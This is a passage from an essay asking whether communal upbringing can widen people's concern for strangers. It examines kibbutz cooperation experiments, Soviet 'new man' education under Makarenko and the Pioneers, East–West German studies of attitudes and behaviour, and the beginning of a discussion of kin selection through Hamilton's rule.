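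All of this is about generosity between members. Neither birth on the kibbutz nor the fraction of life spent there made a detectable difference to generosity towards outsiders. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that the upbringing didn't widen people's concern. But only 61 members played with outsiders, and probably no more than about a quarter of them were born on a kibbutz, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

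### Prayer, meals and equal pay

Some adult habits on the kibbutz may have mattered, even if childhood there did little. On the religious kibbutzim, men are supposed to pray together three times a day, while women's religious duties are mostly private. Men who went to synagogue every day took 27.2 shekels from the envelope, and men who went less often took 33.1. How often women went made no difference. On the secular kibbutzim, where men and women took almost the same amount, members who ate more often in the communal dining hall took slightly less.

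Ruffle and Sosis think that demanding public rituals build trust and signal commitment. They may be right, but the men who were already most committed may have prayed most often. Every member in this study played with someone from their own kibbutz, so the results can't show whether daily prayer made men kinder in general or only more loyal to their kibbutz.

Sosis and Ruffle (2004), in *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also conclude that religious kibbutzim are more cooperative than secular ones. The averages in *Does It Pay To Pray* don't show this. Religious men took 29.9 shekels and religious women 33.7, while secular men took 30.1 and secular women 30.5. Religious members appear more cooperative, by about seven shekels, only after adjustments for what they expected their partner to take and several other things. Ruffle and Sosis adjust for years lived on the kibbutz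 only among religious members, and for dining hall meals and outside jobs only among secular members. So the seven shekels seem to be the gap between a religious newcomer and a secular member who never eats in the dining hall, and there can't have been many such pairs. The finding about daily prayer is easier to believe because it appears without any adjustment.

After the debt crisis of the 1980s, many kibbutzim began charging members for what they used, and some went on to pay them different salaries. Sosis and Ruffle found that among kibbutz members, only those whose kibbutz had kept equal sharing were more cooperative than city residents. Many people on the reformed kibbutzim must have lived for decades under the old rules, and some had grown up under them. If those years had made them lastingly more cooperative, we would expect some of the effect to survive the reforms. Perhaps members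 of the unreformed kibbutzim cooperated because their communities still rewarded and expected it. Or perhaps the kibbutzim that reformed were those whose members had never been as committed, or those that had lost their most committed members.

### Who left

Anyone could leave a kibbutz, and many people born there did. In *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004), the economist Ran Abramitzky studied who left by following individuals from the 1983 Israeli census to the 1995 one. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, which uses similar data, reports that people who left were better educated than those who stayed, and that people who joined had been earning less than those who did not. We would expect this if people respond to money, because equal sharing lowers a surgeon's income and raises that of a poorly paid clerk. It also means that not everyone who joined was an idealist.

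*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2008) casts doubt on Ruffle and Sosis's argument that staying was a sign of commitment because members could leave easily. It finds that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, but that a kibbutz's wealth held people back, since those who left could not take their share of the houses and factories. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. The four kibbutzim in the first experiment were fairly prosperous, so some of the people born there may have stayed to keep their share of the wealth.

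Departures can distort estimates of what a kibbutz upbringing does, even if the upbringing affects every child in the same way. Suppose that, of a hundred people who grew up on a kibbutz, half would take 30 shekels from a stranger and half would take 40. The average is 35, the same as in the city. Then forty of the less generous half leave for better-paid jobs. The sixty who remain take 31.7 on average, and a researcher who visits the kibbutz will conclude that it raises generous people.

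Abramitzky measured education and earnings, not kindness, so that work doesn't show whether the people who left were more selfish than those who stayed. If they were, the experiment is stronger evidence against kibbutz upbringing than it appears, because even the members who stayed were no more generous to outsiders than city residents were. But a doctor might leave for a bigger salary or to work in a poor town where nobody else will go. If enough people left for the second reason, the kibbutzim may have raised some unusually benevolent people whom Ruffle and Sosis could not have tested because they had already left.

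In a fairer test, researchers would find everyone born on a set of kibbutzim in, say, 1960, wherever they live now, and have them play the game with strangers. Their cousins who grew up in cities could play too, to control for some of what the families have in common. Ideally, some of the strangers would come from outside Israel, because the founders taught children to serve the nation, and a game between Israelis can't show whether anyone's concern extended beyond it.

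## What was the Soviet "new man" meant to be, and how was he trained?

The Communist Party, which took power in Russia in 1917, could use the schools, newspapers, youth organisations and police of a vast country to form its "new man", whereas the kibbutz founders raised children in a few hundred small settlements. Its leaders often wrote that he would serve humanity, but they also wanted him to serve his class, the party and, later, the Soviet homeland.

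Grzybowski (2018), in *Idea wychowania nowego człowieka (homo sovieticus) i jej odzwierciedlenie w założeniach programowych*, traces the idea of the "new man" to Russian radicals of the 1860s. One of them, Pyotr Tkachev, wrote that the man of the future would have a single passion, the happiness of the majority. But Tkachev did not count the happiness of enemies, and he was ready to class a great many people as enemies. The *Catechism of a Revolutionary* (1869) told its readers to stifle friendship, love, gratitude and family feeling, and to regard whatever helped the revolution as moral. Godwin had also attacked gratitude and family feeling, but he wanted people to help whoever would benefit most. Someone who followed the *Catechism* would lose ordinary partiality without gaining any concern for outsiders.

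### Three versions of the new man

*The Concept of the "New Soviet Man" and Its Short History* (Soboleva, 2017) divides the history of the idea into three periods. In the first, from the 1900s to the early 1930s, Marxists argued about what a new humanity would be like. The philosopher Alexander Bogdanov thought that modern industry teaches workers to reason scientifically and cooperate, making them a "universal class" able to represent the interests of all society. He wanted them to develop their own culture before the revolution, and he expected the new man to form himself freely and gradually. Leon Trotsky, a leader of the revolution, replied that there would never be a proletarian culture, because the workers were taking power to abolish classes and make way for a human culture.

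In *Literature and Revolution*, Trotsky predicted that people would learn to control their instincts, and even their digestion, until the average person reached the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. But he thought universal kindness had to wait until socialism arrived. While the class struggle lasted, he expected revolutionary literature to be full of social hatred. In 1923 he told an audience at a communist university that the party wanted to create "fighters, revolutionists".

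A 1928 discussion in the youth newspaper *Komsomolskaia Pravda* largely settled what the new man should be like. He would be a committed Marxist, an internationalist and a collectivist, educated and healthy, and ready to sacrifice himself for society and for future generations. Of all the official descriptions, this one comes closest to impartial concern, because it includes concern for foreigners and people not yet born.

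In the second period, from the 1930s to the 1950s, party resolutions and newspapers set the norms of Soviet morality, and the theoretical debate stopped. Soboleva thinks the Bolsheviks were a kind of utilitarian, judging conduct by whether it maximised the general welfare as defined in Marxism-Leninism. Since the party decided what Marxism-Leninism meant, a citizen could hardly appeal to the general welfare against the party. People were supposed to learn by copying heroes, such as the record-breaking coal miner Alexei Stakhanov. Grzybowski notes that Stalin compared the Soviet citizen to a screw in the great machine of the state.

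The third period began in 1961, when the philosopher Alexander Shishkin published the first Soviet textbook of Marxist ethics. Academic philosophers now studied the inner life of individuals and admitted that personal and social interests can conflict. But they still expected the individual to conform to the collective, and Soboleva stresses that they wrote about the Soviet person rather than human beings in general.

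### Humanity or the working class?

In an October 1920 speech on what young people should learn, Lenin told the Young Communist League, or Komsomol, that "our morality is entirely subordinated to the interests of the proletariat's class struggle". But much of what he asked its members to do was ordinary kindness, such as teaching the illiterate to read, growing vegetables for hungry towns and helping to distribute food. He complained that under capitalism nobody cared about the old and the sick. He also said that a peasant who keeps surplus grain while others starve is an exploiter. Godwin had said something similar about the man with ten pounds to spare.

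Under Godwin's rule, a landowner's hungry child would get the grain if she needed it most, but under Lenin's, feeding her would depend on whether it helped the class struggle. Lenin argued that the struggle would end exploitation and so raise all of human society to a higher level. If he was right, a person who cared about everyone equally might still have chosen to fight for one class. But his argument depends on a forecast of what a revolution would achieve, and young people who acted on it would get no practice in caring about anyone on the other side.

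Forty-one years later, the same mixture appears in the *Moral Code of the Builder of Communism* (1961), twelve principles that the Communist Party of the Soviet Union adopted at its congress. Two of them seem to cover everybody. One is that "man is to man a friend, comrade, and brother", and the last is solidarity with the workers of all countries "and with all peoples". A third condemns national and racial hatred, though the friendship it calls for is between the peoples of the USSR. But the first principle is devotion to the communist cause and love for the socialist motherland, and the eleventh is "intolerance towards the enemies of communism, peace, and freedom of nations". Most of the others are about work, honesty, public property and duty, and would suit almost any society.

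A citizen who took all twelve principles seriously would have had reason to help a starving foreigner, unless the foreigner was an enemy, and in practice the party decided who the enemies were.

### Makarenko's detachments

Nikolai Bukharin, another party leader, was unusually frank about methods. In *Bringing Up The Young Generation* (1922), a speech to the Komsomol, he compared rules of conduct to a carpenter's technique. He argued that young people who want socialism have to do what produces it, just as a carpenter who wants a stool has to plane wood and not dance. He recommended holding contests with prizes in everything from football to chess, and putting slogans on walls, because capitalists had found that advertising works. He wanted the young to feel comradeship, to defend the honour of their group, party, class and state, and to have an instinctive "passionate hatred toward our class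 opponents".

The most influential Soviet method came from a schoolteacher in Ukraine, Anton Makarenko. War and famine had left thousands of children homeless, and in 1920 the authorities asked him to set up a colony for some of them and for young offenders. The Gorky Colony had room for 120 children, who studied and worked on its farm (Zilberman, *Anton Makarenko*, 1988). In 1927 Makarenko moved to the Dzerzhinsky Commune near Kharkov, where pupils spent five hours a day in production and four in school. The commune supported itself and built two factories, which made electric drills and cameras.

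Each child belonged to a detachment for as long as he stayed. Every day the detachment sent its members to work in temporary brigades, which competed for points. A child's points and his marks in class counted towards his detachment's total, and the detachment was held responsible for the behaviour and progress of all its members. Children also took turns being in charge. According to *Makarenko System* (Dorotich, 1961), a boy could be the all-powerful commander on duty and an ordinary worker in the same week, which Makarenko thought would teach him both to command and to obey.

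Makarenko concluded that adults have little direct influence on a child, while other children have a great deal, so he seldom dealt with children individually. If a boy kept coming late to the workshop, the educators would take it up with his detachment, which gave the other boys their own reasons to make sure he came on time. Makarenko called this "parallel" influence.

Makarenko combined the pressure with respect. His rule was to demand as much of a person as possible and to show him as much respect as possible. He regarded the demands as a form of respect, since they assume that a young thief is capable of better. In *Anton Makarenko (1888-1939)*, a sympathetic Soviet account, Filonov (2009) denies that the collective crushed its members. He writes that it protected each child's rights and that firm tradition forbade older pupils to harm younger ones, but he concedes that coercion was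 involved when a child defied the group. Zilberman adds that when the interests of the child and the collective conflicted, Makarenko put the collective first.

The points system gave children a reason to help others in their own detachment. A boy who was good at fractions would help a slower member, because the slower boy's marks were lowering the group's total. He had no such reason to help a boy in a rival detachment, whose failure would do him some good. Makarenko wanted the small group to lead its members on to the larger collective of Soviet society, but the points encouraged them to favor their own detachment.

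Makarenko also said it is easy to teach someone to behave properly in front of him or the collective, but very difficult to teach them to do so "when no one hears, sees". Mozi had made the same point about servants who work only when their master is looking. Good behaviour in private is especially hard to teach or test with a method that relies on the group, because the group is always there. Dorotich asks whether Makarenko's pupils remained collectivists after they left or had only been "forced altruists", and leaves the question open.

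Makarenko wanted to raise a loyal member of the working class and the party who could be "chivalrous, harsh, kind, or ruthless, depending on circumstances". Educational officials attacked his system at first, partly because it looked military. In 1936 the party abolished pedology, a rival school of child study, and Makarenko rose quickly. Many ordinary schools experimented with his system after the Second World War.

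### Pioneers and classrooms

Most Soviet children experienced these methods in a milder form. The party founded the Young Pioneers in 1922 for children aged 9 to 14 and put the Komsomol directly in charge. The three ends of the Pioneers' red scarf stood for the generations of communists, Komsomol members and Pioneers. In *Organization Among the Pupils*, Nearing (1926) thought that the new schools' most tangible result so far was their pupils' organisations, which the tsarist state had ordinarily forbidden.

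Schools also made older children responsible for younger ones. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who had worked in the Soviet Union, described the practice in an interview, *Dr. Urie Bronfenbrenner discusses his book "Two Worlds of Childhood"* (Studs Terkel Radio Archive, 1970). A class of ten- or eleven-year-olds would adopt a first-grade class, walk the children to school, play with them and help them with their problems. The school judged the older class partly by how well the younger one was doing. This seems a better design than rival detachments, because the older children's success depended on the welfare of people outside their own group. Bronfenbrenner thought it worked, and described five Russian teenagers who ran up to his four-year-old son in the street, hugged him and danced in a ring with him. But he also thought Soviet education stressed loyalty and obedience so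 much that people treated any difference as immoral.

Teachers and classmates enforced the norms partly through public criticism. *On the Evils of Individuality* (Idashkin, 1961), an article in a Soviet psychology journal, describes Victor K., a Moscow boy who wanted to be a writer and began to compare Soviet books unfavourably with Western novels. His school publicly ridiculed his views. He dropped out and lived off his parents for over a year while he prepared to become a great writer. Idashkin blames the school for not finding Victor a place in its literary circle, but never considers that he might have been right about the novels.

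Idashkin also admits that schools could not tell from marks and discipline whether pupils believed what they had learned. In 1959 a tenth-grader with a satisfactory record wrote a final examination essay rejecting Soviet literature altogether. The school had rewarded him for years for correct answers and good behaviour.

### The boy who denounced his father

Pavlik Morozov was the Pioneers' most famous hero. In the official story, as retold in the London Review of Books' *Informer 001*, his father Trofim headed the village council in Gerasimovka. In 1932 Pavlik found out that Trofim was helping kulaks, the richer peasants, to resist the state's drive to force farms into collectives. He reported his father to the political police, and relatives murdered him and his little brother in revenge.

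The murders were real, and the historian Catriona Kelly has read the case file in the archive of the Russian security service. Kelly (2010), in *Polychronicon 139*, writes that the local police, who had the bodies of two boys, aged 13 and about 9, at first blamed a family row. Within days the district's political police were looking for a kulak conspiracy. According to *Comrade Pavlik* (Kirschenbaum 2006), a review of Kelly's book on the case, the denunciation became prominent only when the national press took up the story about two months later, and the novelist Maxim Gorky then promoted it. In the book, Kelly judged it "not proven" that Morozov had made the denunciation. By 2010 she wrote that he "almost certainly never did so".

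Even if Pavlik denounced nobody, the legend shows what its promoters wanted children to admire. Like the son in Godwin's fire example, Pavlik puts a public good above his own father. But Godwin's son has to ask who will benefit and by how much, whereas a child who heard about Pavlik at a Pioneer campfire learned that the kulaks were enemies and so had no reason to ask what would happen to their families.

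Propagandists could make Pavlik a hero, but they had less control over what children admired in him. Some children did denounce adults, but Kelly concludes from memoirs and interviews that young people in the 1930s often responded more to Pavlik's self-sacrifice than to his informing. By the 1940s they preferred war heroes and Timur, the lovable hero of an adventure story.

### Replacing the family, then restoring it

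In the early 1920s Trotsky expected society to take over the care of children from the family. He thought housework and child-rearing weighed on the family "like a millstone", and that removing this burden would free women from near-servitude. The kibbutz founders hoped for much the same and built children's houses. The Soviet state had too few schools and teachers to do anything similar nationwide, and Makarenko's colonies took in children who had already lost their homes.

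By 1936 official policy had reversed. The state banned abortion and promoted traditional family values, which made Pavlik an awkward hero because he had informed on his father. Propagandists turned him into a model pupil and said less about the denunciation. The family also became a place to train the new man. Makarenko published a book for parents in 1937. He believed that children need their parents' love, but that too much of it makes them selfish. In advice reprinted by Red Star Publishers, he warns parents against having only one child, who may become a despot, and recommends a large family, where children learn to live as a collective.

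The party revived part of the earlier plan in 1956, when it decreed a new kind of boarding school based on Makarenko's ideas. Kibbutz parents voted to end communal upbringing after trying it, but most Soviet parents never had the chance to try it, so the state's change of course is poor evidence about whether communal upbringing is compatible with human nature.

### Selflessness corrupted, or loyalty from the start?

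On one reading, the Soviet project aimed at selflessness but was corrupted by power. Soboleva contrasts Bogdanov's new man, who was to develop freely, with the real Soviet man, whom the state formed by force because it wanted a uniform society quickly. Dorotich describes similar views among Western scholars of Makarenko. Irène Lézine and Leonhard Froese thought his methods had value apart from the Soviet state's use of them. Frederic Lilge thought the system could not produce the new man because the party cared more about controlling the masses.

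On the other reading, the aim was always loyalty, and leaders asked for it in the language of selflessness. Gerhard Möbus argued that Makarenko had really designed an education to prepare people to serve Stalin. Grzybowski describes the Pioneers as an instrument of indoctrination, and quotes Bukharin as saying that coercion, beginning with shooting, was a method of making communist people out of the human material of capitalism.

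The dates support the second reading, at least for the party's leaders. Lenin tied morality to the class struggle in 1920 and Bukharin called for hatred in 1922, before Stalin had control. A defender of the first reading could attribute this hostility to the civil war they had just fought, but then it should have faded as the danger did. It softened, but intolerance towards enemies was still one of the twelve principles in 1961.

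Still, leaders who wanted only obedience had little need to promise brotherhood with all peoples, since the promise gave citizens a standard for criticising them. Many communists probably did want everyone to flourish in the end, and thought this justified training children to hate some people in the meantime. They were then teaching partial motives in the service of a standard that was, in a sense, impartial. Godwin had also ended up with an impartial standard and partial motives, but he wanted each person to keep checking their affections against the general good, whereas the party did the checking for everyone.

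The two aims would diverge when kindness conflicted with loyalty. A Pioneer who secretly took bread to the hungry children of an arrested kulak would gain nothing and risk a good deal, so organisers who wanted selfless people should have been proud of her. But the heroes they held up to children were revolutionaries, record-breaking workers and a boy who was said to have informed on his father for helping kulaks.

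## What did Soviet and East German upbringing leave behind in people?

To learn how children raised under communism turned out, researchers have compared them with people who grew up elsewhere. Some tested Soviet schoolchildren in the 1960s. Others surveyed or tested adults around the time communism collapsed and afterwards, especially in Germany, where one nation had lived under two systems for forty years.

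### The lost test paper

Urie Bronfenbrenner thought the most important difference between Soviet and American schools was *vospitanie*, or upbringing. *The second parent* (Garey, 2022) explains that Soviet teachers had to form a child's character as well as teach subjects, with "Communist morality" as the stated aim. In experiments described in *Two Worlds of Childhood* (1970), Bronfenbrenner tested whether Soviet children were better than American children at resisting friends who wanted to misbehave.

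He gave about 150 twelve-year-olds in each country a series of dilemmas. In one, some friends find a sheet that their teacher has lost, with the questions and answers for tomorrow's test. Some of them want to keep quiet so that they all get better marks. Each child said whether they would go along with the others or refuse, and how certain they were. In other dilemmas, the friends want to steal fruit from an orchard, run away after breaking a window, or leave a sick friend alone and go to the cinema.

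The children answered some of the dilemmas after hearing that only the researchers would see what they wrote. For other dilemmas, the researchers said they would put everyone's answers on a chart and show it to parents and teachers the following week. For the rest, they said they would show the chart to the class.

Soviet children were much less willing to misbehave under all three conditions. When the children expected their classmates to see the chart, American children became more willing to misbehave, while Soviet children became less willing. Classmates influenced the Soviet children about as much as parents and teachers did. Makarenko, who tried to influence each child through the group, would have expected classmates to have this effect.

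A child who refuses to use the test paper because it would be unfair to other pupils should refuse no matter who is watching. In both countries, children's answers changed with the audience, so the experiment partly measured a wish for approval. Apparently, Soviet children expected their classmates to approve of good behaviour, while American children expected theirs to approve of mischief.

The answers that only the researchers would see are better evidence of what the children valued, and the Soviet children gave more approved answers there too. They may have come to believe in the school's rules. But their schools criticised pupils in public, so they had some reason to doubt that their answers would stay secret, and saying that one would refuse is easier than refusing.

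Even if all the answers were sincere, many were about obeying adults. Only a few dilemmas concerned someone else's welfare, and in the clearest of these the person who needed company was a friend. Shepherd, who later compared Mormon, Catholic and public-school children, read the test critically and concluded that it measured two basic types of moral response. A single score can't show whether Soviet children did better on both.

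Bronfenbrenner also found that pupils at Soviet boarding schools, who spent much more time with their classmates, gave the approved answers even more often than pupils at day schools. This makes it more likely that the upbringing had an effect, although the families who used boarding schools may have differed from the rest. The upbringing probably made children conform to adult standards even in front of their friends. The experiments hardly tested whether it made them care more about other people.

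### Moscow and New York

By about 1990 many people thought communism had produced a new kind of person, though not the kind its leaders wanted. They called this person *homo sovieticus* and said he lacked initiative, avoided risks and left responsibility to others. The economists Robert Shiller and Maxim Boycko and the survey expert Vladimir Korobov doubted that this type of person existed.

For *Popular Attitudes Towards Free Markets* (1990), Shiller, Boycko and Korobov gave the same telephone interview to random samples of people in Moscow and New York in May 1990. About a third of people in each city thought it fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when demand is high. Muscovites were somewhat less willing to let money settle personal problems, and they felt less warmly towards business. But they were about as concerned as New Yorkers about unequal incomes, and about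 as convinced that people need material rewards to work hard.

If decades of teaching people to put the collective first had worked, we would have expected the Muscovites to be more troubled by inequality and less impressed by bonuses. Boycko and Shiller later explained that they had used their impressions of the two countries to design questions that would bring out differences in attitude, which makes the similarities more convincing. Still, the Muscovites answered in the fifth year of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and by then people in the capital may have changed their minds, or changed what they were willing to tell a stranger on the telephone.

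In *Hunting for Homo Sovieticus* (1992), the same three researchers distinguished attitudes from circumstances. For example, a Ukrainian who doesn't open a bakery may be timid, or may expect officials to take it away from him. They surveyed people from formerly communist populations (Russians, Ukrainians and East Germans) and capitalist ones (Americans, Japanese and West Germans), and concluded that circumstances mattered more than attitudes. This is evidence against a deep change of character, for better or worse. But the surveys were about economic life, and someone who accepts high flower prices may still give a great deal to strangers.

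### Ten marks and a loser

Germany offers a better comparison, because East and West Germans shared a language, had lived in one state until 1945, and by the mid-1990s used the same money. In *Types and patterns*, Ockenfels and Weimann (1999) used this comparison to test a common belief in Germany that easterners were still more cooperative and less selfish than westerners.

Fifty economics students in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, and fifty in Bochum, in the west, played a game in groups of five. In each round, a player had ten tokens. Keeping a token earned the player 0.6 "labdollars", while putting it in a common fund earned 0.2 for each of the five. Contributing a token therefore cost the player 0.4 and gave the other four 0.8 in total. After ten rounds, the experimenters grouped the more generous players together, and everyone played ten more. In those rounds, the western students contributed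 about 26% of their tokens and the eastern students about 13%. The gap had been wider in the first ten rounds.

Players in a repeated game may contribute only because they hope that others will do the same. The second game removed that motive. Three students, who did not know who the others were, each had a two in three chance of winning 10 marks. Before learning whether they had won, they said how much they would give to the losers if they did. They played only once, and nobody could trace a gift to the person who made it.

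If there was one loser, 47% of the 60 students in Magdeburg would have given nothing, compared with 21% of the 120 in Bonn. The average gift was 1.62 marks in Magdeburg and 2.46 in Bonn. Students who gave anything gave a little over 3 marks on average in both cities, close to the 3.33 that would have left all three players equal. So nearly all of the difference between the cities came from the share of students who gave nothing.

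Economics students gave less than others, and they made up 38% of the Magdeburg sample but 19% of the Bonn sample. If Magdeburg had had the same share of economics students as Bonn, its average gift would have been about 1.79 marks, so the mix of subjects explains roughly a fifth of the gap. Among students of other subjects, the difference between east and west was still statistically significant.

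The students also guessed what others would give. The average guess was 1.60 marks in Magdeburg and 2.47 in Bonn, and both were almost exactly right. Ockenfels and Weimann infer that the two cities had different norms, and they think it would be misleading to call the easterners less fair. That is reasonable if fairness means doing what people around you expect, but less so if the question is about impartial concern. When one player loses, the other two win, and a winner who cared about the loser would have a reason to give more if they expected the other winner to give little.

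Ockenfels and Weimann suggest that people in East Germany learned from shortages to help their family and close friends but to look after themselves in large, anonymous groups. If they are right, living with shortages shaped people's behavior more than lessons about comradeship did. They also mention another possible explanation, that easterners had come to think selfishness was normal in a market economy and so felt entitled to act selfishly. The experiments, run about five years after reunification, can't distinguish between the two explanations.

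*Still different after all these years* (Brosig-Koch, Helbach and colleagues, 2011) compared behaviour in 1995 and 2009 and found that easterners still showed less solidarity than westerners, with no sign of convergence. The paper suggests that social behaviour changes slowly because what one person does depends on what others do. People who see nobody around them giving learn not to expect help or offer it, and their neighbours learn the same from them.

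The later result makes it harder to blame East German schools. A typical student in 2009 had been a small child when the Berlin Wall fell, too young to have joined the Pioneers. Parents and teachers could have passed on the old norms, or something else about the region could have kept solidarity low. West Germans studying in the east also behaved more like eastern students than like students in the west. They may have adapted to local habits, or the students who chose to go east may already have been unusual.

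The games are therefore poor evidence that communist upbringing made people selfish. They are better evidence that it didn't leave people much more generous to strangers. If it had, something else would have had to more than cancel out the effect within five years.

### Who should look after the unemployed?

Political views changed in the direction the regime wanted. In 1997 and 2002, a large German household survey included questions on whether the state or private forces should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) compared the answers of people who had lived in East Germany before reunification with those of people who had lived in the West. In 1997, easterners were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to say that the state should be wholly or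 mostly responsible, after allowing for differences in income, work and education.

The gap between East and West Germans was much bigger among older people. Easterners born in 1930 or earlier were 21 to 49 percentage points more likely to favour the state than westerners of the same age, compared with 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975. Between 1997 and 2002 the overall gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About a third of the change came from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and the rest from individuals changing their minds. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this rate the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

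That forecast now looks too optimistic. When the survey repeated the question in 2017, easterners still favoured the state more than westerners did, and the gap had not narrowed significantly since 2002 on four of the five subjects. Even among people born in the 1990s, those with eastern parents were more likely to want the state to support families.

A voter may want the state to support the unemployed because he cares about strangers, because he expects to lose his job, or because the state has always done it, so wanting this does not show that he is benevolent. Someone who thinks that helping strangers is the government's task may even feel less obliged to help them himself. This would reconcile the survey with the solidarity game, but it is a guess, because nobody gave both to the same people.

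### Were the two Germanies alike to begin with?

All these comparisons assume that East and West Germans would have been much the same without communism. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations already differed before communism. The border followed the old boundaries of states and provinces. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in what became East Germany and 25.4% in what became West Germany. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up about 47% of the eastern labour force and 36% of the western one. About 91% of easterners were Protestants, compared with 49% of westerners, and eastern Protestants took communion less often than western ones.

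About a fifth of the East German population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Compared with native westerners, they had more education, were more likely to be white-collar workers or self-employed, and wanted the state to do less. So the people who stayed were not a representative sample of those who had lived there in 1945.

These departures could explain part of the gap in 1997. Suppose that half of all Germans in 1945 would have wanted the state to provide, but only 30% of the fifth who left would have. The figure among those who stayed would then be 55%. That five-point rise is about a third of the gap, and the older political differences could account for some of the rest.

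The age pattern doesn't prove that communism shaped easterners' views. Older easterners had lived longer under communism, but many had also grown up in the more left-wing east of the 1920s and 1930s, or with parents who had. Individuals' changes of mind after 1990 are better evidence, because neither the old differences nor the departures would lead us to expect them. Becker and colleagues accept that communism had some lasting effect on political views, but think earlier studies may have overstated it.

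The older political differences are less of a problem for the solidarity game. If left-wing voting goes with generosity, the east should have started out more generous, and the later gap would understate the change under communism. But low church attendance might mean the east started out less generous, and nobody knows whether the people who fled were more generous than those who stayed.

### Foreigners and other strangers

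The Moral Code called for solidarity "with all peoples", so views about foreigners test the programme more directly than views about pensions. *The Legacy of State Socialism on Attitudes toward Immigration* (Lange, 2021) used the same household survey for 1999 to 2016. People who had lived in East Germany were 4.5 percentage points more likely than westerners to be very concerned about immigration, and the gap showed no sign of closing. It grew by about seven points in 2015 and 2016, when many refugees arrived.

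The shock of reunification can't be the whole explanation. Another survey, of 808 East Germans and 1,700 West Germans, was done in March 1990, after the wall fell but before the two states merged. Easterners were already ten points more likely to say that immigration bothered them. The age pattern is the reverse of the one for views of the state. The difference appears among people born after East Germany was founded, while easterners born earlier were mostly no more hostile than westerners of their age. Inherited differences would not produce this pattern, and Lange's evidence about prewar antisemitism suggests that the east had been, if anything, less hostile to outsiders.

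Lange thinks two features of the regime were responsible. Its leaders promoted friendship between peoples but also told citizens that western countries and opponents at home threatened them. The secret police, the Stasi, also recruited ordinary people to inform on colleagues, friends and relatives, which taught everybody to be careful whom they trusted. In the years when the household survey included questions about trust, the gap in concern about immigration fell from 2.8 points to 0.2 once Lange controlled for trust in others. This fits the explanation about informers, but people may say they distrust strangers because they dislike foreigners. East Germans also had little contact with foreigners, which could have made them wary whatever they learned at school.

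In other surveys that Becker and colleagues review, easterners also trust other people less than westerners do. This difference has not faded, although easterners' trust in institutions has moved towards the western level. Communism may have caused some of this gap in trust, but low church attendance in the east before the war suggests that easterners may already have been less involved in their communities.

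Of the traits researchers have measured, communism most clearly changed support for a protective state. It probably also made people warier of outsiders, and Soviet schools seem to have strengthened conformity among children. However, opinions about immigration are a poor measure of impartial concern, since someone who worries about crowded schools may still donate to famine relief. Distrust is a poor measure too, because it is a belief about what strangers will do, and people who hold it may still care what happens to those strangers.

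None of these studies had people divide money between a neighbour and a foreigner, so they can't show whether anyone who grew up with the Moral Code gave the two equal weight. The solidarity game comes closest, because students could give real money to someone they would never identify, with no reward for doing so. But the recipients were students in the same city.

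## How much of human partiality is fixed?

None of the four movements is known to have raised a generation that gave strangers the same weight as family, and according to the fixed-nature explanation, none could have. But people who call partiality natural can mean at least three things. They may mean that people develop it unless somebody works to prevent it. They may mean that a programme can change it only through years of effort or by making its members unhappy. Or they may mean that no upbringing could change it.

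A left-handed girl will write with her left hand if nobody interferes. Schools used to make such children write with the right hand, and many learned to after a lot of correction. Writing with the left hand was their default and was hard to change, but it wasn't fixed. However, a girl who had learned to write with her right hand might still throw a ball with her left. A programme can likewise change the behaviour it drills without changing the underlying preference.

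There is good evidence that people are partial by default, and some evidence that this is hard to change. The evidence that nobody could change it is much weaker, and most of what people cite for that claim supports only the claim that partiality is the default.

### Hamilton's rule

The best-known reason to expect partiality is kin selection, the process by which natural selection favours genes for helping relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 the conditions under which a gene that makes its bearer help others will spread. Helping leaves the helper with *c* fewer surviving children and the recipient with *b* more. Their relatedness, *r*, is, for a rare gene, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited a copy of the helper's gene from a shared ancestor. On average, helping loses copies of the gene in proportion to *c* and gains copies in proportion to *r* times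 *b*, so the gene spreads if *rb* > *c*.

For full siblings, *r* is a half, because whichever parent gave the helper the gene had a one in two chance of giving it to the sibling as well. For first cousins it is an eighth. There is a half chance that the gene came from the parent who links the cousins, a half chance that this parent's brother or sister also carries it, and a half chance that the brother or sister passed it on to the cousin. For strangers *r* is about zero. A gene for helping spreads only if the help reaches other carriers more often than chance would, so *r* doesn't count the nearly identical DNA that all people share.

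Suppose a woman gives away food in a famine, and on average one fewer of her own children survives and three more of the recipient's do. If the recipient is her sister, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the gift. If the recipient is her cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, and selection opposes it. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for the gift to leave more copies of the gene. No gain to a stranger would be large enough unless the stranger or someone else later helped her in return. Relatedness is a quarter for a brother's child and about zero for a neighbour's baby, so Hamilton's rule predicts the difference in affection that Mencius pointed out.

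This explains why people might be born ready to favour their relatives, but a rule about which genes spread doesn't determine what people can learn to want. Because people can't see genes, selection could only give them feelings that respond to signs of kinship, such as having nursed a baby or grown up in the same house. Those signs can be present without kinship, and adoptive parents love children who are unrelated to them. Selection also acted on average outcomes for people's ancestors, and living people can want things that do nothing for their genes. For example, some couples use contraception so that they can afford to travel.

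If family feeling depends on signs of kinship, such as growing up together, rather than on genes, then Plato had some reason to hope that guardians raised together would feel like brothers. This kind of affection can extend to an adopted child or a whole nursery, but it would still exclude most people, because nobody can grow up with everyone.

### Generosity and war

Kin selection doesn't explain why people make sacrifices for unrelated members of their own group. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) discusses an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave money to others and favoured those who spoke their own language. Each gift cost the giver exactly as much as the recipient gained, so Hamilton's rule (*rb* > *c*) would not favour giving even to an identical twin, for whom *r* is 1.

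Choi and Bowles asked whether generosity within a group could have evolved together with hostility to outsiders. In their model, people are either altruists, who give up something to benefit their group, or non-altruists. They are also either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant, and they inherit the two traits separately. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial people who aren't altruists won't risk their lives for the group.

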